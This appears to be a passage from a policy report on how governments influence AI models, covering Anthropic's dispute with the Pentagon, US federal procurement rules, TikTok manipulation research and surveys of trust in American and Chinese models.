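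On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with a decision by a federal court in northern California on a parallel designation of the company. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

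### Turning the Pentagon's argument around

The Pentagon argued, and the majority agreed, that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. One reason to think so is that a supplier can change how its model behaves after the sale, and a customer that has built the model into its systems may not notice at first. Anthropic objects that the majority's rule applies "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". If so, a customer like the Pentagon can exclude a supplier without proof that the supplier has interfered or plans to.

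A foreign buyer could use the same argument against the US government. Suppose Brazil's health ministry wants an American model to help doctors write up their notes. Like any customer, it has reason to worry about what the supplier might change, but it also has to consider what the US government might make the supplier change. GSA has raised this possibility about other governments. In June it asked for comments on the risks of foreign control, where "changes to the LLM could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". If Brazil copied GSA's June draft and replaced "U.S." with "Brazilian", its ministries would have to favour Brazilian models over American ones.

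By GSA's own standard, downloading an American model would not fully answer the concern. The October clause exempts fully open models, whose developers publish their data and code as well as their weights, from the foreign-control requirements, but it does not exempt models with only their weights published. This difference makes sense if the worry is about behaviour, because someone who has only the weights cannot see what the developer trained the model on, though GSA does not explain it in these terms.

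The Brazilian ministry's argument needs one more step than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon objected to the supplier's own policies, while the ministry's fear comes true only if the US government wants a change and the company makes it. The dispute provides some evidence on each point. Washington made a demand and imposed a heavy penalty for refusal. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But Anthropic refused publicly, though another supplier might have agreed quietly.

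The Pentagon's demand also concerned its own use of Claude. Nothing in the dispute shows an attempt to change what Claude tells people in other countries, so the dispute is better evidence of the government's leverage over a supplier than of behaviour exposure. A victory for Anthropic would not fully protect foreigners either, because the surveillance restriction it defended covers only Americans. The argument from a supplier's power applies more easily to access exposure, which the export-control order of June 2026 had already made real.

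### How a rule for federal models could reach foreign users

The order does not require a company to change anything it sells abroad. Whether a change made for the US government also reaches foreign customers depends mostly on which part of the product the company changes.

A university in Cape Town might use an American model to summarise research on racial gaps in hiring. The order lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with DEI. If the developer responded by training its main model to avoid the concept, the university's summaries would change too, but they would stay the same if the developer instead put an instruction in the system prompt of its federal product.

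A company can cheaply vary system prompts and filters between customers, but separate weights are expensive because it has to train, test and update a second version with each new model. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep one set of weights and adapt the product around it. Under GSA's March draft, the government would have tested each system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a supplier could have passed by adding a federal system prompt without changing its main model. The October clause does mention training, but requires only reasonable efforts.

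The March draft would also have given the government exclusive use of any version customised under a contract, so a supplier could not have sold that version abroad. This could also have encouraged suppliers to make changes to their main models first, because they would have kept the rights to work done independently of the contract.

The October clause gives a contractor seven days to report any material change that makes a model substantially more biased, less truthful or less restrained. A company that sells the government the same model as everyone else has to consider this duty even when it updates the model for other customers. It might find a separate federal version simpler, or it might avoid changes that federal officials could object to.

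Anticipatory compliance, in which a company changes its model before anyone asks, is the hardest route to observe. It is most likely when rules are vague and penalties are large. The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is vague, and the government can suspend a model at any time. Under the March draft, GSA could also have kept its test questions secret and required suppliers to follow, as far as possible, any OMB directives on AI issued during the contract. A cautious developer might make its main model more guarded about race and sex to avoid failing a test it couldn't see. Chinese companies have a similar reason to forbid more than their regulator demands.

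There are also good reasons to expect little change. Companies can meet much of the order through disclosure, and producing documents costs less than retraining a model. A company with many foreign customers could lose business if they come to think, as Mittelsteadt predicted, that its answers follow Washington's preferences.

It is still unclear whether the order has changed American models' political answers. Companies change their training data between releases for many reasons, and Bhatia and colleagues showed that such choices alone can move a model's stance on immigration, so comparing a model from before July 2025 with a later one would not isolate the order's effect. A better test would be to ask the federal and foreign versions of one model the same questions on the same day. A difference would suggest that the company had confined its changes to the federal product. But identical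 answers could mean either that the company had changed nothing or that it had changed the shared model, so testers would also need older versions and the company's training records. The bias results that suppliers give agencies under M-26-04 could help, if either published them.

### Removing bias or adding it

The administration argues that developers had already put ideology into their models and that the government should not pay for the result. The order's main example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, Vikings and America's founders, in images users requested. Another model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but accepted the same request for other races. The administration also argues that removing such distortions makes a model more accurate and that companies remain free to sell whatever they like to other customers.

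These examples show that a developer's choices about values can produce false or unequal results. The order's third example, in which a model said one should not "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, is less convincing because the model made a bad moral judgement rather than a factual error. It is hard to see how a rule about truthfulness would produce the right answer.

Critics object that the order lets the government decide what counts as ideology. DEI is the only ideology it names, and its list of suspect concepts includes systemic racism and unconscious bias. Researchers study both and disagree about how much they explain. A model trained to avoid these concepts would describe that research less accurately, which would violate the order's truth-seeking principle.

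GSA's revisions partly address this objection. Quinn Anex-Ries of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology told Will in *‘Hallelujah’* that the pared-back clause offers "less opportunity for political weaponization", though an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital-rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the model's supplier.

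Later administrations could also apply the same wording to different opinions. Foreign customers have reason to care about that discretion whichever side is right about the present order. If the order changes the model they use, the US government has influenced the model's answers, even if the change makes them more accurate.

### How the American rules differ from China's

The Chinese and American rules differ most clearly in scope. A company that rejects China's content rules cannot serve the mainland public, while an American company that rejects the order's principles loses only federal customers. China's standard also sets a pass rate for a model's raw output, whereas the American clause requires reasonable efforts and relies heavily on disclosure.

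The Anthropic dispute slightly narrows the difference in scope. The Pentagon's exclusion covers its own use of Claude and contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon information systems, so a company can lose business from private customers as well as from the government. Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public with both restrictions in place.

Both governments publish their main rules. The American process has been more open to argument. GSA released two drafts, held a public listening session, received more than 75 comments over the summer and dropped much of the language that critics disliked. How the government applies the rules may be harder to see. The March draft did not require GSA to reveal its tests, and officials in either system can press a supplier in private.

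The two systems differ most in access to courts. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, whereas China's 2023 measures contain no procedure for challenging the content rules. The July 2025 order gives companies no right they can enforce against the government, so a supplier must rely on another law, as Anthropic did. The September ruling suggests that such a challenge is harder to win when the government cites national security.

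## TikTok: suspected state influence over what people see

The D.C. Circuit deferred to the government on national security when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, as it had in a December 2024 case about TikTok. The Chinese company ByteDance owned the short-video app, and US officials feared that China could use it to collect Americans' data and secretly influence what they saw. The second risk is a form of behaviour exposure, and TikTok is the closest precedent for how courts, researchers and users respond to it.

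### How the 2024 law works

TikTok's main page is a feed of videos that an algorithm picks for each user, based on what they have watched, followed and commented on. Staff can also promote or demote particular videos. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), ByteDance owns the algorithm and develops it in China, where the law requires the company to help with state intelligence work.

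In August 2020 Trump tried to ban the app and force its sale, but federal courts blocked the ban. ByteDance then negotiated with the government over safeguards throughout 2021 and 2022 without reaching an agreement. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act with large majorities in both houses.

The law set a deadline of 19 January 2025 for ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operation. Without a sale, companies such as app stores and hosting firms are forbidden to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States, but users are not punished. A sale has to end Chinese control, any cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, and any agreement to share data with it. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

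The president can designate other apps that a foreign adversary controls, if they have more than a million monthly users and pose a significant threat. This part of the law covers apps on which people generate, share and view content, so it probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that only answers its own user.

### What the courts accepted, and on what evidence

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). It held that stopping China from collecting Americans' data and stopping it from covertly manipulating content were each compelling reasons for the law.

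The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had ever made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. But it told the court that ByteDance and TikTok's global arm had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand. It also pointed to a Communist Party committee inside ByteDance, which in 2022 was headed by the company's chief editor and included at least 138 employees. The government predicted from this that TikTok "would try to comply" if China asked it to manipulate what Americans saw. The judges accepted the prediction, and found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content on China's orders.

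TikTok had proposed that the American company Oracle inspect its code. The government replied that even if Oracle could check every line, China could still exert influence through commercial features that a code review would miss. The court deferred to that judgement and also agreed that a disclosure rule cannot remedy covert manipulation.

On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent, relying only on the government's concern about data collection. Because that concern has nothing to do with what people say on TikTok, the justices applied a less demanding test than the appeals court had. They concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so they did not rule on the manipulation argument. They also accepted that China might not yet have used TikTok to obtain Americans' data. Both courts allowed the government to act on what China could do,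 without proof that China had done it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad the court had not endorsed the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. The Supreme Court's ruling therefore supports restrictions based on data exposure but does not settle whether behaviour exposure can justify them. An American government that wanted to ban a foreign AI model solely for its slant could cite the appeals court's ruling, but not the Supreme Court's.

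### Comparing TikTok with its rivals

Researchers outside TikTok cannot inspect its algorithm, so they have compared its content with that of its American rivals. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) counted posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram, a method TikTok had used a month earlier to answer accusations of bias against Israel. Instagram had about two posts for every one on TikTok under hashtags on pop culture and American politics, roughly in line with its larger number of users. The ratio rose to 11 to 1 for hashtags about the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region), 15 to 1 for Taiwan and 38 to 1 for Tibet.

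Paul Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, objected that the study had compared all posts since each app began. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so Instagram had years of extra posts on older controversies. He pointed to surges of American interest in Tibet in 2008 and 2016, although the first came before Instagram launched. He also noted that TikTok's users are younger and may care about different subjects.

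The difference in the apps' ages explains some results, but it explains less well why Instagram had 8.5 times as many posts about Ukraine, since both apps were well established when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. On TikTok, one hashtag supporting Kashmir showed over 225 million posts, almost ten times the total for all the American political hashtags in the sample. The institute took this as a sign of promotion, but a count that extreme could also mean that the data were faulty.

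A later study, *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025), avoided the problem of old posts by examining search results. In July 2024, the researchers posed as American 16-year-olds and created new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. They searched for four terms and collected up to 300 videos per term on each platform. Two analysts independently classed each video as favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, critical of it, neutral or irrelevant, and a third settled disagreements.

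| Search term | Critical: TikTok | Critical: Instagram | Critical: YouTube | Irrelevant: TikTok | Irrelevant: Instagram | Irrelevant: YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | 19.6% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 45.6% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| Tibet | 5.0% | 31.7% | 12.0% | 30.9% | 4.7% | 33.0% |
| Uyghur | 10.7% | 84.0% | 19.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Xinjiang | 2.3% | 17.3% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

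TikTok returned the smallest share of critical videos for every search term, but it did not consistently return more favourable ones. For Xinjiang, about half the results on each of the American platforms were favourable, compared with 24% on TikTok. If TikTok was tilting its results, it did so mostly by leaving out criticism, much as Chinese models leave facts out of their answers.

The American platforms also differed widely from each other. On Instagram, 84% of the videos found by searching for "Uyghur" were critical, compared with 19% on YouTube. Neither platform has a Chinese owner, so a large gap between two platforms does not by itself indicate government influence.

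Finkelstein and colleagues tested whether TikTok searches returned more videos favourable to China because users preferred them. Critical videos averaged about 114,000 likes and favourable ones about 28,000, yet the searches returned nearly three times as many favourable videos as critical ones. This is good evidence that demand does not explain the results, but a difference in supply still could. If TikTok's younger users post little about Tibet, a search will find few critical videos, however popular each one is. The average for critical videos also rests on only 84 videos, and a few very popular ones could account for most of the likes.

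The researchers also surveyed 1,214 American adults. Those who spent more time on TikTok rated China's human rights record more highly (a correlation of 0.33), and some of the association remained after adjusting for age, politics and use of other platforms. TikTok may have changed people's views, or people who already liked China may have spent more time on the app.

TikTok dismissed a preliminary version of the study as a "non-peer reviewed, flawed experiment", according to Radio Free Asia's *TikTok promotes pro-China bias on Tibet, Taiwan, Uyghurs*. The study has since appeared in a journal. Its researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance, and they call the findings preliminary until independent teams repeat them. Some of the researchers belong to the institute that ran the hashtag study, so the two studies are not independent.

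A year later, a Polish team adapted the method for *Algorithm Manipulation* (Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek, 2026). They searched TikTok in Polish twice a week from July to October 2025 and classified about 9,590 results. Only 1% of the results for Xinjiang were critical of China, and 89% of those for "re-education camps in China" were unrelated to the subject. But 77% of the results for "Tiananmen Square massacre" were critical. Results for Taiwan were mostly neutral travel videos, and none promoted Beijing's claim to the island.

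The Tiananmen result does not fit blanket censorship. The researchers suggest that TikTok may be allowing criticism on one subject to look impartial, but on that reasoning both a lack of criticism and plenty of it would count as evidence of manipulation. The wording of the search may be a better explanation, since anyone who titles a video "massacre" has already rejected the official account. The researchers did not test a rival platform, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the algorithm is biased or Chinese propaganda channels just post a great deal. Favourable videos about Xinjiang became more common around the region's official anniversary in September, which suggests that posting by these channels explains at least part of the pattern.

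Together, the studies make it likely that people searching TikTok for some subjects sensitive to Beijing find less criticism than they would on Instagram or YouTube, but they don't establish why. ByteDance may have arranged it, under pressure or to stay on good terms with the Communist Party, or it may be an unintended result of how TikTok's search works.

### What users did

TikTok became one of the most popular apps in the United States despite years of official warnings. By 2024, four years after Trump's first order, it had about 170 million monthly US users. In 2023 a third of American adults under 30 regularly got news from it, according to a Pew survey cited by the Network Contagion Research Institute. The warnings may still have put some people off, but nobody knows how fast TikTok would have grown without them.

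As the deadline approached in January 2025, some TikTok users moved to Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), a Chinese app with no proper English interface. It became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to DFRLab's *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu’s brief popularity reveal about US-China relations* (2025). DFRLab cites one report of 700,000 new users in two days and another estimate of nearly 3 million, which is still under 2% of TikTok's American users.

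These users were reacting to the US government's threat to take TikTok away, and they chose an app at least as exposed to Beijing's influence. Losing access evidently mattered more to them than Chinese control, though some may have moved as a protest or a joke. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, describes how TikTok went dark in the United States shortly after the ruling but soon returned. New users could not download it from the Apple and Google app stores until 13 February.

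Trump, by then back in office, repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business, with Oracle among its main investors and ByteDance keeping just under 20%. Within days some users complained that the app was blocking videos critical of immigration raids and messages containing the word "Epstein". TikTok blamed a power failure at an American data centre. The complaints are not proof of censorship, because users can't tell a technical fault from a deliberate block when an upload fails.

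The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that daily uninstalls of TikTok rose by nearly 150% over about five days, compared with the previous three months, while the number of active users stayed roughly level with the week before. Few people delete an app on a normal day, so uninstalls can more than double without much effect on total use, and some of those who leave come back. The rise is therefore evidence of a short burst of anger, but only weakly suggests that users left for good. The episode also suggests that changing the owner did not end suspicion of the feed, since some users now suspected investors friendly to Washington.

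### What carries over to AI models

The courts' reasoning about data applies directly to hosted models, which expose data in the same way. The evidence about manipulation is harder to apply to models because they write their own answers, while a feed selects other people's posts.

When a feed hides a post, its author may notice and complain. A young Uyghur, for example, told Radio Free Asia that TikTok had removed a comment accusing China of genocide. Researchers could collect such complaints about TikTok, but not about an AI model that leaves a fact out of an answer, because no author has lost a post.

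A feed also leaves more public evidence than an AI model does. Posts, hashtags and likes stay visible, so researchers could count them years later. In the European Union, large platforms must also file their moderation decisions in a public database. TikTok filed about 100 million, or 64%, of the decisions examined in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). The database does not show how the algorithm ranks the posts that remain, but no comparable public record exists of AI models' answers to users. An auditor can test a model with new questions, but can see its past answers only if users saved them.

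Models are also easier to test because an auditor can put the same question to several of them on the same day. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models with text on subjects sensitive to China, such as the persecution of the Uyghurs. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the time, at almost the same rate in English and Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the time. The researchers supplied every prompt, so differences between the models' users cannot explain that gap, though they might explain TikTok's. Researchers can also keep a copy of an open-weight model and compare it with later versions, which they could never do with TikTok's algorithm.

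A forced sale would remove less state influence from an AI model than from TikTok's feed. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that TikTok's new owners could show the same mix of videos, and that only China's ability to manipulate that mix would end. The buyer of an AI company would also be free of the home state's future orders, but the model would keep the values already trained into it until the buyer retrained it.

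TikTok users' loyalty is also a poor guide to how chatbot users would behave. Someone who leaves TikTok gives up an audience and the creators they follow. A chatbot works just as well without other users, so people can switch more easily if they come to distrust it.

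## Whether users trust a model less because of its country

In a 2026 poll across 15 countries, people on average trusted American AI models more than Chinese ones. Distrust of state influence could explain this, but so could general dislike of China or greater familiarity with ChatGPT.

The kind of trust also matters. People may trust a system's competence, believing that it works well, or its intentions, believing that the system or the people behind it are honest and wish users well. A translator in Prague might rely on a Chinese model for Czech contracts and still suspect that it would soften an article about Tibet. Evidence that a government had altered a model should mainly damage trust in intentions, though a model that leaves out facts is also less competent. When pollsters ask only whether people "trust" a model, the answers mix the two kinds of trust.

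### Which countries' models people say they trust

Public First, a London consultancy, questioned more than 18,000 people for the 15-country poll. It calculated "net trust" by subtracting the percentage who distrusted a country's models from the percentage who trusted them. Japan came first with +22, the United States second with +16 and China tenth with −8, as Chen reported in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026). People trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

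Public First did not poll in China, so China's score lacks the home support that may have raised the American and Japanese ones, but this can't explain the gap. If every country counted equally, adding a Chinese sample in which everyone trusted Chinese models would raise China's score only to about −1. Removing the American respondents, even if all of them trusted American models, would leave the United States at +10 or higher.

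Doubts about China's technical ability don't explain the gap either. In 11 of the 15 countries, respondents put China ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. The Next Web describes this as a clear majority view, but Chen reports "at least 40 per cent" for Canada, Britain and France, which suggests that it was only the most common answer in some places. Respondents rated China higher on capability but lower on trust, as one would expect if many thought Chinese models work well but doubted the intentions behind them.

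Japan's first place suggests that the answers partly reflect a country's general reputation. Few respondents outside Japan are likely to have used a Japanese model, so they were probably judging Japan itself. China's models drew both strong trust and strong distrust, which is not visible in its score. A score of −8 could mean that 46% trusted the models and 54% did not, or that 10% did, 18% did not, and the rest were undecided.

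American models also faced distrust, with 19% of respondents outside the United States saying they did not trust one, yet most people who distrusted US models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. More than three-quarters of all respondents said it was important to keep their data inside their own country. This is a concern about data exposure, and someone could have it without suspecting the model's answers.

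### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked about trust in governments rather than in AI models. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, including the United States. Between January and April 2025, interviewers questioned 28,333 adults outside the United States, by phone in countries such as Japan and Germany and face to face in others, including India and Brazil. The chapter *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives medians, so half the countries had a higher figure and half a lower one.

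Pew repeated the question in seven middle-income countries in 2026, as part of a 37-country survey described in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026). The 2026 figures below come from *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026).

| Median share of adults | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
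| Trust it to regulate AI, 25 countries, 2025 | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| Do not trust it, 25 countries, 2025 | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Trust it to regulate AI, seven middle-income countries, 2026 | 34% | 35% | 43% |

The two surveys covered different sets of countries, so the last row does not show that world opinion turned towards China in a year. The 2026 respondents who trusted China most included people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. In 2025, people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were already more likely to trust China than the United States (The National, 2025).

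People in those four countries also viewed China more favourably in general. Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, said that opinions of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year, and this probably raised trust in its regulation of AI. Researchers published much of the evidence of censorship in Chinese models around the same time. Most respondents had probably never seen it, so the improvement does not mean they had considered and dismissed it.

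Pew asked whether each government could regulate AI effectively, which is more about competence than intentions. A user in Pakistan could think Beijing very capable of controlling AI companies and, for that reason, doubt a Chinese chatbot's answers about Xinjiang. High trust in a government as a regulator is therefore only weak evidence of trust in models made in that country.

People tend to favour their own government as well as their own country's models. A median of 55% of adults in the 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 32% did not, according to the South African news site IT-Online. In India, 89% trusted their country to do so. Li (2025) ran parallel surveys in China and the United States about the global governance of AI. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, according to a summary in *Institutional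 Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026).

In Li's results, Chinese and American respondents ranked the governments in mirror image, which looks more like the effect of national rivalry than of what each government has done to models. China sets content rules for every public AI service, while the American order covers only federal purchases. If people were judging by those policies, at least some Chinese respondents should have rated Washington more kindly than Americans rated Beijing. The rankings do not show how strongly either group felt, so the policies could still have deepened the distrust on one side.

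### One chatbot under two names

Real American and Chinese models differ in price, fame and quality as well as nationality. Liu and colleagues removed those differences by presenting GPT-4o as either the American DiscoveryAI or the Chinese ZhengheAI. They preregistered their predictions, including that the chatbot would persuade people less when it was labeled Chinese.

The participants were Americans recruited in April 2026 through Prolific, an online research panel. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, but 53% had a university degree, compared with 37% nationally. Each participant first rated their agreement with one of two statements, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The scale ran from 0 to 100 with no neutral option.

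Participants then read an introduction that called the chatbot "state-of-the-art" and rated it on eleven statements about trust. Some measured what the researchers call human-like trust, such as whether the model "likely cares about our well-being". Others measured functionality trust, or confidence that the model can do its job. Each participant then had a three-round written debate with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the participant's position. Finally, participants rated their agreement with the debated statement again and judged how objective the chatbot had been.

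Before the debate, the gap in human-like trust was small, at 0.26 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the American-label group would report more of this trust than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 57% of the time. For functionality trust, the results were about 20 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one.

On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the chatbot's side, average agreement rose from 25 to 36 after the debate. The study could rule out a difference in persuasion between the labels larger than 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest it was designed to detect, but not a smaller one. The evidence that the label had no effect was weaker in the debates about surveillance (about 3.5 to 1) than in those about social media (14 to 1).

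The researchers used the transcripts to check whether people had resisted the "Chinese" chatbot without reporting it. A newer OpenAI model, which was not told which label each person had seen, rated all 1,209 messages from participants. People conceded about three times as many points in the later rounds as in the first, and the rate was the same for both labels. Only ten messages insulted the chatbot or its origin, four under the American label and six under the Chinese one. Participants also raised slightly fewer counterarguments against the "Chinese" chatbot, but that difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

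Trust in a chatbot's intentions may not always make people easier to persuade. Among participants who debated surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those with more human-like trust moved less towards its position, while those with more functionality trust moved further. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who thought of the chatbot as having intentions also asked whose interests it served. The analysis was exploratory, and they treat this pattern as an idea for future research.

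### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment took place in one country, with invented brands, polite conversations and only three rounds of debate. Beijing had no obvious stake in either topic, as it would in Taiwan or trade. GPT-4o also argued like an American model, so participants never saw the stock passages and omissions that researchers have found in DeepSeek's R1. A Chinese label might matter more if the chatbot gave people a reason to be suspicious.

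Parts of the study's design probably made the country label more noticeable than it is in ordinary life. The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country afterwards, whereas many ordinary users may never learn where a model comes from, especially when another company has built it into an app. But the introduction to the chatbot praised it as a product of Chinese innovation, which may have softened the reaction.

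Persuasion also differs from adoption. Participants had to talk to the chatbot the researchers assigned them. Given a choice, someone who doubted ZhengheAI's intentions might never start a conversation with it, even if they would be open to its arguments once they did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a foreign label gives people little protection against persuasion, but weaker evidence about whether the label drives away customers.

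### When state influence increases trust

Huang and colleagues found a case in which a link to a government may help a model rather than hurt it. Between February and April 2025, they surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months. They measured cognitive trust (competence and reliability) and affective trust (emotional attachment and perceived goodwill) in DeepSeek and ChatGPT. They also measured institutional trust, or confidence in the integrity and competence of the country's governing institutions.

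People with more institutional trust had more affective trust in the domestic model, DeepSeek, and judged it more competent. DeepSeek's advantage was weaker among people with less institutional trust. Regulation by Chinese authorities may therefore reassure some users and worry others, depending on what they think of those authorities.

People may trust a domestic model more partly because it fits their language and culture, which Huang and colleagues, citing Shen and colleagues (2026), call a "domestic AI advantage". But that fit does not explain why the advantage varies with institutional trust, since DeepSeek's Chinese is equally fluent for users who distrust the government.

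A survey taken at one time cannot show that institutional trust caused the preference. Patriotism could increase both. Some respondents may also have been wary of criticising the country's institutions or its best-known AI model, which would make the two kinds of trust look more closely related than they are. The respondents were mostly young students, and all had used a foreign product. Because China restricts access to ChatGPT, using it generally takes a VPN or a mirror site. People willing to do that probably like foreign models more than the average Chinese user does, so the survey may understate the preference for domestic ones.

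These respondents were judging their own state, and a foreign user has less reason to see Chinese regulation as protection. But Pew's results suggest that some people abroad think well of Chinese regulation. A Malaysian who trusts Beijing to regulate AI might not trust a model less after learning that Beijing supervises it.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A model backed by the user's own government might therefore be received more warmly in Singapore than in France, although people who trust a government to regulate AI may not trust that government's model.

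### Which exposure people have in mind

Few surveys ask people why they distrust a foreign model, but answers to some questions hint at the reasons. In 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, found that 71% of American respondents and 87% of EU respondents were open to using Chinese models. More than half of those respondents would use the models only if they were hosted outside China. The survey was about AI adoption, and its respondents were people interested in using AI, not a cross-section of the public. They probably knew more than most people about the difference between a model and the computers it runs on.

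Hosting a model abroad doesn't change the values it learned in training, so the respondents who set this condition were probably thinking of data or access, or had decided they could accept the model's behaviour. A company that wants a model to sort invoices, for example, has little reason to care about its answers on Tiananmen Square.

It is harder to tell why 29% of respondents in the United States and 13% in the EU ruled out Chinese models altogether. Some may have worried about slanted answers or hidden flaws in the software. Others may have had an employer that forbids Chinese products, or disliked China. The higher American share fits the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, but it may also reflect differences in who answered the survey in each region.

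### Separating evidence of influence from dislike of a country

Distrust that comes from a country's reputation exists before people learn what its government has done to a model, while distrust caused by state influence should appear or grow when they learn of that influence. To detect the second kind, researchers have to compare people who know about the influence with similar people who do not, or compare the same people before and after they learn of it.

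The polling company Morning Consult asks people in more than 40 countries whether they trust AI brands "to do the right thing" (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). This question comes closer to measuring trust in intentions than Pew's does. Between April 2025 and April 2026, trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market the company tracked. Trump's order on "woke" AI and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic both happened during those twelve months, so the surveys offer a rough before-and-after comparison.

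Neither event caused a general collapse of trust in the two best-known American chatbots. But trust could have risen because more people had used them, and it might have risen faster without the news from Washington. Many respondents had probably never heard of the federal purchasing rule. The Pentagon's dispute was with a different company, and the comparison ends before the Fable cutoff of June 2026.

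Another experiment comes closer to testing the effect of evidence, though it concerns party politics rather than foreign governments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a model is less persuasive when people perceive it as politically biased. Liu and colleagues contrast this with their own result and suggest that Americans may feel more hostility towards the other party than towards China. The results may also differ because people who are told that a model is biased learn something about the answers they are about to read, whereas people who are told only the company's nationality have to guess.

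No published experiment appears to have varied the evidence of state influence while keeping the model's country the same. Such an experiment could use one model and one stated country, and give each group of participants a different news report about the model before they used it.

| What participants read | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| The company has opened a new office | How much people trust a model from that country without any evidence of influence |
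| A law lets the government order changes to the model | Whether legal power alone reduces trust |
| The government demanded a change and the company refused | Whether resistance protects a company's reputation |
| The government demanded a change and the company made it | Whether actual influence does more damage than legal power |
| The company made the same change for its own commercial reasons | Whether people object to the state's role or only to the altered answers |

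The most important comparison is between a change made on government orders and the same change made for commercial reasons. If trust fell equally in both groups, people would be objecting to unreliable answers, whoever was responsible for them. If it fell more after the government's order, the difference would reflect distrust of state influence itself. If trust was already very low among people who had read only about the new office, and hardly lower among those who had read the other reports, the country's reputation would be the better explanation.

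The researchers would need to measure trust in the model's competence and trust in its intentions separately, and let participants choose between the model and an equally good rival at different prices. They could also ask the model about a subject in which its home state has a stake, such as a disputed island, and a neutral one, such as a tax form. People who feared only political slant would still rely on it for the tax form. Offering some participants a version that ran on their own computers would show how much of the distrust was about data.

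A comparison between two groups would need about 230 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.26 standard deviations in the study by Liu and colleagues. A study with five groups would therefore need about 1,200 people in each country surveyed. Testing whether the same evidence harms a Chinese model more than an American one would take more people, because the researchers would be comparing two differences. To detect a gap of 0.26 standard deviations between those differences, they would need about 460 people in each of four groups. Each model would have one group that sees evidence of influence and one that doesn't.

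## Whether people and firms use foreign models less

In surveys, people outside China mostly trust Chinese models less than American ones, and the evidence of state influence is strongest for Chinese models. Yet their use abroad has grown a great deal since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, which would be surprising if that influence drove users away. The size of the growth depends on the measure. Chinese services received about 6% of visits to chatbot websites in August 2025, while Chinese models processed more than half the text on a large marketplace for developers in November 2026.

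### Visits to chatbot websites

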